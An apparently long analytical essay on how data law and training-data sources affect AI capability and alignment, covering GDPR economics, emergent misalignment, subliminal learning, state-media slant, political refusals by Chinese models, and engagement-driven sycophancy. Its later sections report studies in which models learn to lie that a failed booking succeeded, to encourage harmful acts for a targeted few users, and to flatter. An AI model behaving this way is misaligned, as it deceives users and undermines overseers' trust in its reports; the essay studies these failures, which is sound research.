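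Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. It says closed laboratories may benefit from training on their users' feedback, an advantage that comes from having customers, as it does for Cursor.

Europe's weakness also began before the GDPR. The think tank Bruegel notes that the EU's share of global spending on high-tech research fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, while the American share fell from 55% to 53%. European companies had concentrated on industries such as cars. Bruegel concludes that this has nothing to do with European privacy laws, which it dates from 2018. That goes slightly too far, because the GDPR built on a 1995 data protection directive. The GDPR came too late to cause the early decline, but an effect of the directive can't be ruled out.

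Defenders of permissive law can also object that capital isn't a separate explanation, because the GDPR may itself drive investors away from Europe. If so, a study that compared only equally funded companies would miss that harm. Martin and von Grafenstein report that venture investment in the EU fell behind the American trend after May 2018. But Europe was short of venture capital long before the GDPR, and its energy prices and divided market would remain if the EU repealed the law.

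### Which comparisons can show cause

A ranking of the United States, China and Europe can't show how data law affects AI models, because so many other factors could explain the order. Adding more countries helps only a little, since few have a developer near the frontier.

Studies that compare the same places before and after the GDPR are better evidence, but the law took effect across the EU on one day, so anything else that changed in Europe around 2018 can look like its effect. CNIL adds that American firms are a flawed comparison group because many of them follow the GDPR in order to sell to Europeans, which makes the law's effect look smaller than it is. The American AI boom makes the effect look larger, and nobody knows which error is bigger. CNIL also warns that enforcement was gradual and that results from online advertising, which depends heavily on personal data, do not apply to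 the rest of the economy.

Demirer and colleagues limited the contamination by comparing only domestic firms, so their study can support a cautious causal claim about how businesses use data. The patent studies can support a weaker causal claim about the direction of the effect on invention. None of these studies measured the capability of language models, so they can't support a claim about it.

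The text of the law is nearly the same in Britain and the EU, so comparing them gives good evidence that enforcement affects when products arrive. Beraja and colleagues' study of Chinese police contracts also supports a causal interpretation, but it concerns the effect of data, not of privacy law.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could estimate the effects of privacy laws by comparing countries that adopted them in different years. Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, used this approach to study research spending by drug and biotechnology firms. Because the adoption dates differ, researchers are less likely to mistake a shock in a single year for an effect of the law. For AI, they would have to measure the capability of each developer's models on private tests and know how much computing power and data went into each model.

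The Digital Omnibus could provide another test if it becomes law. Researchers could record the scores of European and British developers before and after, on tasks that depend on data about people and on mathematics, which hardly does. The effect of the law would be

(change in the EU − change in Britain) on tasks about people − (change in the EU − change in Britain) on mathematics

New chips or funding should improve performance on both kinds of task, so subtracting the mathematics scores would remove much of their effect. The weakness of this method is the small number of developers. If Europe produces only three large models a year, as in Draghi's count, one good research team could change the result.

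A lottery would be more convincing. Suppose lawmakers authorised a trial with 200 European start-ups, all with the same allowance of time on public supercomputers. A random half would get a binding assurance that their training is lawful. Separately, a random half would get access to a large set of private records inside a secure facility, with the consent of the people concerned. This would produce four groups of about 50:

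| | No extra data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary legal uncertainty** | Baseline | Effect of data |
| **Binding assurance** | Effect of legal certainty | Effect of both |

Researchers would then compare the models' scores on private tests and the time each start-up took to release a product. If the assurance helped and the records didn't, Europe could gain most of the benefit by clarifying its rules. If the records helped even firms that already had the assurance, the argument for wider data access would be much stronger.

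The trial would estimate each effect by comparing 100 start-ups with another 100. It would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but it could miss a small one. It also couldn't show whether a more permissive law would attract investors and researchers from abroad, because all 200 start-ups would be in the same market.

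## Whether the source of training data changes a model's values

Critics of permissive data access sometimes argue that training on data taken without permission makes a model more likely to flatter its users, help someone break into a server or repeat a government's slogans. Supporters argue that a model trained on more of what people write and do will be better at inferring what they want. Both sides treat the source of the data as a cause of the model's behaviour.

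### Three senses of provenance

People who object to the source of training data may object to who produced it, whether anyone permitted its use, or why it was kept. Suppose a developer trains a model on transcripts of a debt-collection firm's telephone calls. The people on those calls were collectors with targets to meet and reluctant debtors. Whether the use was permitted depends on what the debtors agreed to and what the law required. The firm kept the recordings to teach new staff how to get people to pay. Even if every debtor had consented, the model would still train on thousands of examples of how to press someone who is short of money.

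Now suppose two developers hold copies of the same transcripts, identical to the last character. One obtained them with every debtor's consent and the other stole them. Both train the same kind of model with the same settings. Training is a procedure T that takes a file D and a random seed s (the starting point for every random choice) and returns the model's parameters θ:

θ = T(D, s)

Consent is not an input to training, so both developers get the same model, equally honest or dishonest, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. Permission can therefore affect the model only by changing what is in the file. If the debtors whom the firm treated worst all refuse consent, the permitted file contains gentler calls, and a model trained on it will behave differently.

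A file's author and purpose also affect a model only through the file's contents, but they nearly always influence those contents. For example, a debt collector writes differently from a debtor, and a firm that wants training material keeps the calls that ended in payment.

A developer could record in the data whether each document was used with permission. In 2023, Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues added a toxicity score to each training text so that they could later ask the model for text with a score of zero. A model could similarly learn to treat documents marked "taken without consent" as a separate category. But adding these marks changes the file, so the argument still holds. Whether the theft wronged the debtors is a separate question, because the answer does not depend on how the model turns out.

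### Stories about AI

The most direct evidence that the content of training data affects a model's behavior comes from pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on web text after a keyword filter removed documents that discussed AI or hostile machines such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the total. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

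The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios matched by synthetic documents | Scenarios with no matching documents |
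|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The first column alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario in it, which is close to teaching the model the answers. They generated none for the scenarios in the second column, and the good stories helped just as much there. The bad stories made no difference on those scenarios, so the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit.

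Much of the benefit remained after post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Training on the stories lowered average scores across seven capability tests by two to four points.

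Tice and colleagues tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting badly on a real computer, and they had the resources for only one training run per model. Still, they changed the models' choices a great deal without using anyone's private data. Other models wrote the documents that helped, and a developer under the strictest privacy rules could add them to its training data now.

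### Narrow lessons that spread

Post-training can change a model's behavior with far fewer examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and gets code with a security hole that the answer doesn't mention. The resulting model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. About a fifth of its answers to a set of open-ended questions gave dangerous advice or said, for example, that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

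In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples showed almost no bad behaviour elsewhere. The purpose of the code made the difference because it was written in the request and was therefore part of the training data. If the researchers had recorded the purpose only in their own notes, both models would have come out the same.

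Other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the share of misaligned answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions draw far worse answers than others.

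Training a model on bad code or bad investment tips can make it hostile in general. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Anna Soligo and colleagues that offers an explanation. They found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in nearly the same direction, and they argue that it is easier to train a model to be bad in all areas than in only one.

The same review of the field describes work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed good examples with the bad ones or added harmless training afterwards. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad examples. A bank that trained an assistant on its sales calls, a few of them dishonest, might therefore see nothing wrong until a customer asked about the product discussed in the dishonest calls. The effect could be much weaker with a real archive of mixed calls, because researchers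 made most of these datasets specifically for their experiments, with every example bad in the same way.

### Popular posts and offensive ones

Social media posts are among the data that permissive rules make easier to use. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, further trained four existing models on posts from Twitter (now X). They compared junk posts, which were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, with control posts, which were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then gave every model the same brief training in following instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

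| Score out of 100 | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality questionnaire | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The evidence that junk data harms reasoning is convincing, because reasoning got steadily worse as the researchers raised the share of junk. They found that the models had started to skip steps. More training on clean data repaired only part of the damage.

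The personality result needs more caution because almost any retraining seems to change the questionnaire scores. Training on the control posts alone raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, and an even mix of junk and control posts gave a lower score, 29.4. When the researchers selected junk by writing quality instead of popularity, the narcissism score was slightly lower after training on junk than after training on good posts.

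Popularity predicted the overall harm better than length did. The number of likes was never in the training text, so it could affect the models only through which posts were included. Consent is also outside the text and affects a model in the same way. Popularity selects strongly for a style of writing, but nobody has shown that consent does.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where removing bad text from training data backfires. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until these made up as much as a quarter of the total. They then scored how toxic each model's writing was, before and after trying to correct it. The corrections were steering, which shifts the model's internal signals away from the direction that represents toxicity, and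 preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Toxicity of the model's text, 0 to 100 | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model worse and the corrected one much better. The researchers explain this with a measure of how far a model's representation of one concept overlaps with its representations of others. If v_i is the direction, of length one, that represents concept i inside the model, the overlap is

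E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

A value of 0 means the concept has its own direction, and a value near 1 means it shares a direction with another concept. In a toy model, a concept became more distinct as examples of it became more common. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, medical vocabulary, pushing the model away from insults also worsens its answers about illness. A model trained on many examples of abuse can distinguish the two.

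The benefit peaked at around 10% and shrank after that. The baseline was an unusually clean web collection, so an ordinary crawl may already contain enough abusive text to provide the benefit. The models were also small. But the result fits the odd finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that stories of misbehaving AI left a model better behaved after post-training. A law that lets in more unpleasant text could help alignment if the developer corrects the model after pretraining, and could hurt it if the developer doesn't.

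### Traits hidden in numbers

One experiment seems to contradict the argument from identical files. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything else and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it often named the first model's favourite. They got a similar result with a misaligned first model, whose numbers led the second to give harmful answers. Apparently the source of the data affected the second model, even though the data contained nothing about animals or harm.

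A model told to love cats chooses slightly different numbers from one with no such instruction, and training on those numbers can pass the preference to another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Simon Schrodi and colleagues that located the signal in the tokens where the two models would have made different choices. When Schrodi's team left those tokens out of the training, the preference no longer carried over. Training on exactly the same numbers would have had the same result even if a model with no favourite animal had produced them. The experiment does refute the assumption that someone who reads a file can tell what a model will learn from it.

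The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. It disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-favoring model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard greeting as in training. Without the greeting, the rate was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. Cloud's team had seen the effect in OpenAI's models, whose training method is not public, and in a small image classifier, so LoRA may not be the whole explanation.

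In Cloud's experiments, traits passed between models that started from the same parameters, but mostly not between unrelated ones. If a Chinese company trains its own model on an American model's answers, that model is therefore unlikely to pick up hidden traits, though it will pick up whatever the answers openly contain. The risk is greater when a company trains a model on the output of its own earlier model. A record of which model wrote the data can help such a company find problems it would miss by reading the data.

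### Government text in the training data

Governments can influence models they don't regulate by influencing what people publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this in China. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and about 199,000 more from an app that teaches official doctrine. They then searched for long passages shared with these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection made from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, some 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

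Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were copied or borrowed text elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked every official Chinese site would still train on most of this material. Newspaper opt-outs miss republished articles in the same way.

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model further on scripted articles to test their effect. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after 64,000 articles the model answered no and called China a democratic country. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web pages had the weakest.

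Commercial models respond as one would expect if they had trained on similar text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China, asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that were not about China. The researchers then tested 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. The team has since repeated the audits on current models and found the same pattern.

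The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and people may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do. Also, nobody outside the companies knows what data the commercial models were trained on. But the Llama experiment shows that the mechanism works, and the other results are hard to explain without it.

The researchers also point to an economic cause. State outlets often publish without a paywall, while independent newspapers charge readers and some are suing AI companies. As more newspapers opt out, state media will make up a larger share of the remaining text on politics. Fan and colleagues' model did no worse on political facts when trained without news sites, but their tests did not measure slant. The risk of slant is a good argument for giving developers wider access to journalism, but that access depends on copyright and licence fees, so weaker privacy law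 would not bring the newspapers back.

Some developers filter out state media. Tilde, a Latvian company, screened Russian state propaganda out of the training data for its language model (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). It also filtered Russian text by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses one side of certain debates, such as those on gay rights. The text that remains on the web then suggests a consensus that is partly the result of policing. Filtering can reduce the weight of the official view in the training data, but it can't add the opposing views that people were afraid to write.

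### What Chinese models decline to discuss

Censorship can also act on a model directly, after it has learned from the text. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 60% (Baichuan), 36% (DeepSeek), 32% (Baidu's Ernie Bot) and 10% (ChatGLM) of the time. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

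Besides refusing questions, Chinese models sometimes give false answers, which are harder to notice. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

If censored training text caused these gaps, the models should be much more forthcoming in English, since the censors have removed little English text. Pan and Xu found that models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups were closer together on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models are not simply more reticent in general. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect.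 Those rules regulate training data and also require companies to keep forbidden political content out of their models' answers.

This evidence suggests that companies needing a regulator's approval deliberately restrict their models. Pan and Xu caution that they only observed the models and cannot prove the cause, and ChatGLM's origins in a university may also explain its openness. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* shows why the cause is generally hard to isolate, since a model's home region affects its training text, languages and moderation all at once. Even so, the missing text on Tiananmen that worries Roach is probably the smaller part of the problem, because a Chinese developer could train on the whole uncensored web and would still have to stop the finished model from discussing censored topics.

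### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers sometimes remove material that they are free to use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model could be kept ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further, and earlier safeguards added after pretraining failed within a few hundred steps of such training.

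They compiled a list of technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining text. A gentler version used a small classifier to restore the harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted far longer than those with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

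Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined such prompts with further training. Filtering is also better suited to removing facts than habits. A model cannot recite a laboratory procedure that was not in its training data, but rudeness and deceit are common in ordinary text, and the 4chan experiment suggests that removing them may make a model's behaviour harder to correct.

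Moonshot AI tried something similar on a far larger model in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from its training text and reinforcement learning exercises, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over it.

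One likely reason is that the new model still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, since the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Another is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming. Biology may be easier to separate, because few users need to know how a virus becomes more transmissible.

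No privacy or copyright rule required either removal. Moonshot made the cuts even though a commercial rival, DeepSeek, had an open model that scored 85.7% on the same test. China's proposal a week earlier to control exports of AI technology for generating malware may have contributed to Moonshot's decision.

### Who is missing from the data

The best case that wider access improves alignment starts from the same premise as the identical-files argument. If permission matters through what it keeps out, then strict rules may keep out the wrong things. People who agree to share their data differ from people who don't, as the healthy and prosperous volunteers of UK Biobank show. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population and its members consent half as often as everyone else. Its share of the data is then

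(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) = 5.3%

and a model trained on the data will probably serve that minority worse. If the minority distrusts researchers because of how they treated it in the past, a rule meant to protect it would add to the neglect.

A developer who knows who belongs to the minority can correct for this by giving its records more weight or by collecting more of them. But that requires knowing people's ethnicity, religion or health, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. The same holds for finding out whether a model is unfair in the first place. A bias in error rates is the difference

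P(error | group A) − P(error | group B)

and nobody can calculate it without knowing who is in which group. Guessing from names or postcodes makes the problem look smaller than it is. With groups of equal size and a fraction m of people in each assigned to the wrong one, the measured gap is only (1 − 2m) times the true gap. If a fifth of the guesses are wrong, a gap of ten percentage points appears as six.

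In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe and labeled each by skin type. The labels revealed that the programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Within about a year, all three companies had released versions that were much more accurate for darker-skinned women.

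The EU's AI Act partly reflects this argument. Article 10 lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models.

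This exception is narrow, but testing for bias doesn't take much data. A tester needs roughly 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 8%. A company could pay that many volunteers, although this again raises the problem that people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Correcting the bias can take far more data than finding it, and for that purpose a public register that covers everyone, like Denmark's, has an advantage over relying on consent.

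Broader training data also helps the people it covers only if they want the system to work on them. A skin-cancer detector that fails on dark skin harms patients, and training it on more pictures of dark skin would make it better aligned. A face recognition system that fails on Uyghurs protects them from the police in Xinjiang. Training it on more Uyghur faces would make their lives worse, even though the system would become more accurate and score better on measures of fairness.

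## What happens when watched behaviour becomes the training objective

Developers can change a model far more by rewarding it for clicks, ratings, time spent or return visits than by giving it text to imitate.

Suppose a tenth of a model's answers flatter the user. Training it on more text in which a tenth of the answers flatter will leave that share about where it was. Rewarding the answers that users like can raise it much further. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

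p(y) × e^(β × r(y))

where p(y) is the old probability, r(y) is the reward and β is how hard the developer pushes towards it. If flattering answers earn one point more than the others, their share rises from 10% to 23% at β = 1 and to 69% at β = 3. The model then flatters far more than the people whose text it learned from.

### Turning a conversation into a score

Chai, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, was an early case. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to judge replies instead of paying people to do it. In the simplest version, the team labelled a reply engaging only if the user answered it. Other versions used star ratings or requests for a new reply. The team trained a second model to predict these labels, had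 the chatbot write several replies each time, and showed the user the one that the second model scored highest.

In live tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and user retention rose by more than 30%. Across datasets of 62,000 to 24 million labelled replies, each tenfold increase in data lengthened conversations by roughly another 11 percentage points, with no sign of levelling off.

This is good evidence that behavioural data is useful to a company that wants longer conversations. But conversation length is a proxy reward. Someone may keep talking because the chatbot is entertaining, or because they are lonely and it never ends the conversation. The tests recorded that people stayed and came back, which doesn't show whether they were better off.

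### Why more data does not move the threshold

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A flattering reply praises his courage, while a candid one explains how he could lose the money. We can score each reply from 0 to 1 on its quality and on how much the man approves of it.

| Reply | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.6 |

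The developer gives approval a weight of w and quality the remaining weight, so the reward is

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval

This comes to 0.2 + 0.6w for the flattering reply and 0.7 − 0.1w for the candid one. The two are equal when w = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and above that weight training favours flattery.

The developer has to estimate approval from ratings. Suppose w is 0.8 and 100 users rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With exact approval rates, the flattering reply would earn 0.06 more reward, but noise in the ratings will make the candid reply score higher about 12% of the time. With 10,000 ratings for each reply, that will almost never happen, because the extra data removes the errors that occasionally favoured the better reply.

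At a weight of 0.6, the candid reply should win, and more ratings make that more certain. Extra behavioural data reduces noise, which helps only if the developer has set w below 0.71. More data doesn't move this threshold, because it depends on the true approval scores and not on how precisely they are measured. To favour the candid reply, the developer has to lower w or find a signal that tracks quality more closely.

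Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user even when the user is wrong. They show that training can increase sycophancy even if the developer has unlimited comparisons from raters and a reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly, because the reward model then includes the raters' preference for agreement.

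A majority of raters who prefer agreement is not always enough. What matters is the average of

log(P / (1 − P))

over pairs made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the share of raters who choose the agreeing one. Suppose 55% choose agreement in nine pairs, but only 5% do in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. The average is about −0.11, so the reward leans towards correction. Strong objections to a few terrible answers can outweigh a mild taste for flattery.

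To find out how often reward models favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong answer that the user seemed to believe. They wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When a model wrote several replies and the reward model picked the best, stronger optimisation, meaning more replies to choose from, increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, where the reward already favoured the truth.

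The team proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model endorses a false belief. This requires a program that can recognise when a model does so, which is difficult because users are often right and deserve agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) introduces a test for separating deserved agreement from flattery. It gives the grader labels for how valid each user's claim is, how much is at stake and how open the question is, which a developer can't get from a record of clicks.

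### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

OpenAI had trained the model with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In the restaurant example, this amounts to raising w.

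The checks before release did not stop it. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval a second time, and a model that has learned to win approval at the expense of quality will look better on such a test.

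OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, noticed a problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

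Some of the possible harm is much more serious than irritating praise. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for people's well-being, describes reports of users who became increasingly detached from reality during long conversations. Relatives who read the conversations said the users had taken ordinary supportive phrases as part of their evidence that the chatbot agreed with them. These individual reports show that this can happen, but not how often.

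### Meta's social chatbots

Meta tried to learn from users' reactions over a longer period than OpenAI did with its single update, and published more numbers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of engagement. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

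The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. Meta also built models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It decided not to use these predictions as a direct reward, because they had several faults:

- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them a good night. The prediction model therefore learned to favour flattery.
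- They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, but did to the concrete answer that followed, so long answers scored better than useful questions. (Cursor's reward had the opposite fault and led its model to ask too many.)
- Ratings varied with the type of conversation. The prediction model could score well by recognising a romantic role-play, without judging whether the reply was any good.

Meta kept the predictions for a smaller job, helping to rank candidate replies that the model would later imitate.

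Version 12 failed for a different reason. The reward model scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, far more than usual, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations collected inside Meta. In the live trial, active users engaged 2.9% less. The chatbot had moved into a range of behaviour where the reward model's predictions of engagement were unreliable, and was also using many more emojis. Meta responded by treating any such win rate above 65% as a warning.

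More data can help with a failure like that. When Meta trained on conversations with the latest version instead of older ones, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher. The newer conversations helped the reward model predict what engages people, but they could not make engagement a better measure of what is good for them. Meta's published list of response measures covers emojis, length and preachiness, but not flattery.

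### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A flattering model treats every user in much the same way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to single out the users who reward bad behaviour. The researchers started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

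In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to give such replies.

The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by having most users reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else. It recognised those 2% from descriptions of their character and circumstances. An inspector who read a random sample of its conversations would probably have found little wrong.

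Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem too. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about the ticket to another form of deception, talking users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

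The experiment shows that users who reward harmful advice can be very rare and still teach a model to treat them badly, which matters for a company that trains on millions of ratings. It can't show how many real users would reward such advice, because its users were simulated and the researchers instructed some of them to do so.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the single user with an audience that chose between competing messages. Two small models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities each chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages and the audience's reasons, then had another model check the trained models' messages for problems.

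| Share of messages with the problem, % | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misdescribes the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

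The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate on the same task fell. Most of the other increases are a few percentage points or less, but they are fairly consistent, and they appeared even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so what the model had learned from simulated customers also worked on real ones. Training also made the model slightly less honest. If sellers compete on persuasion, customers may choose a seller who trains a model this way over a more honest one who refuses.

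### What people click and what they say they want

Social media feeds have used behaviour as an objective for longer than chatbots have, and with real people. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The algorithm chose posts by predicting actions such as replying, reposting and lingering. The participants then rated all the posts in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

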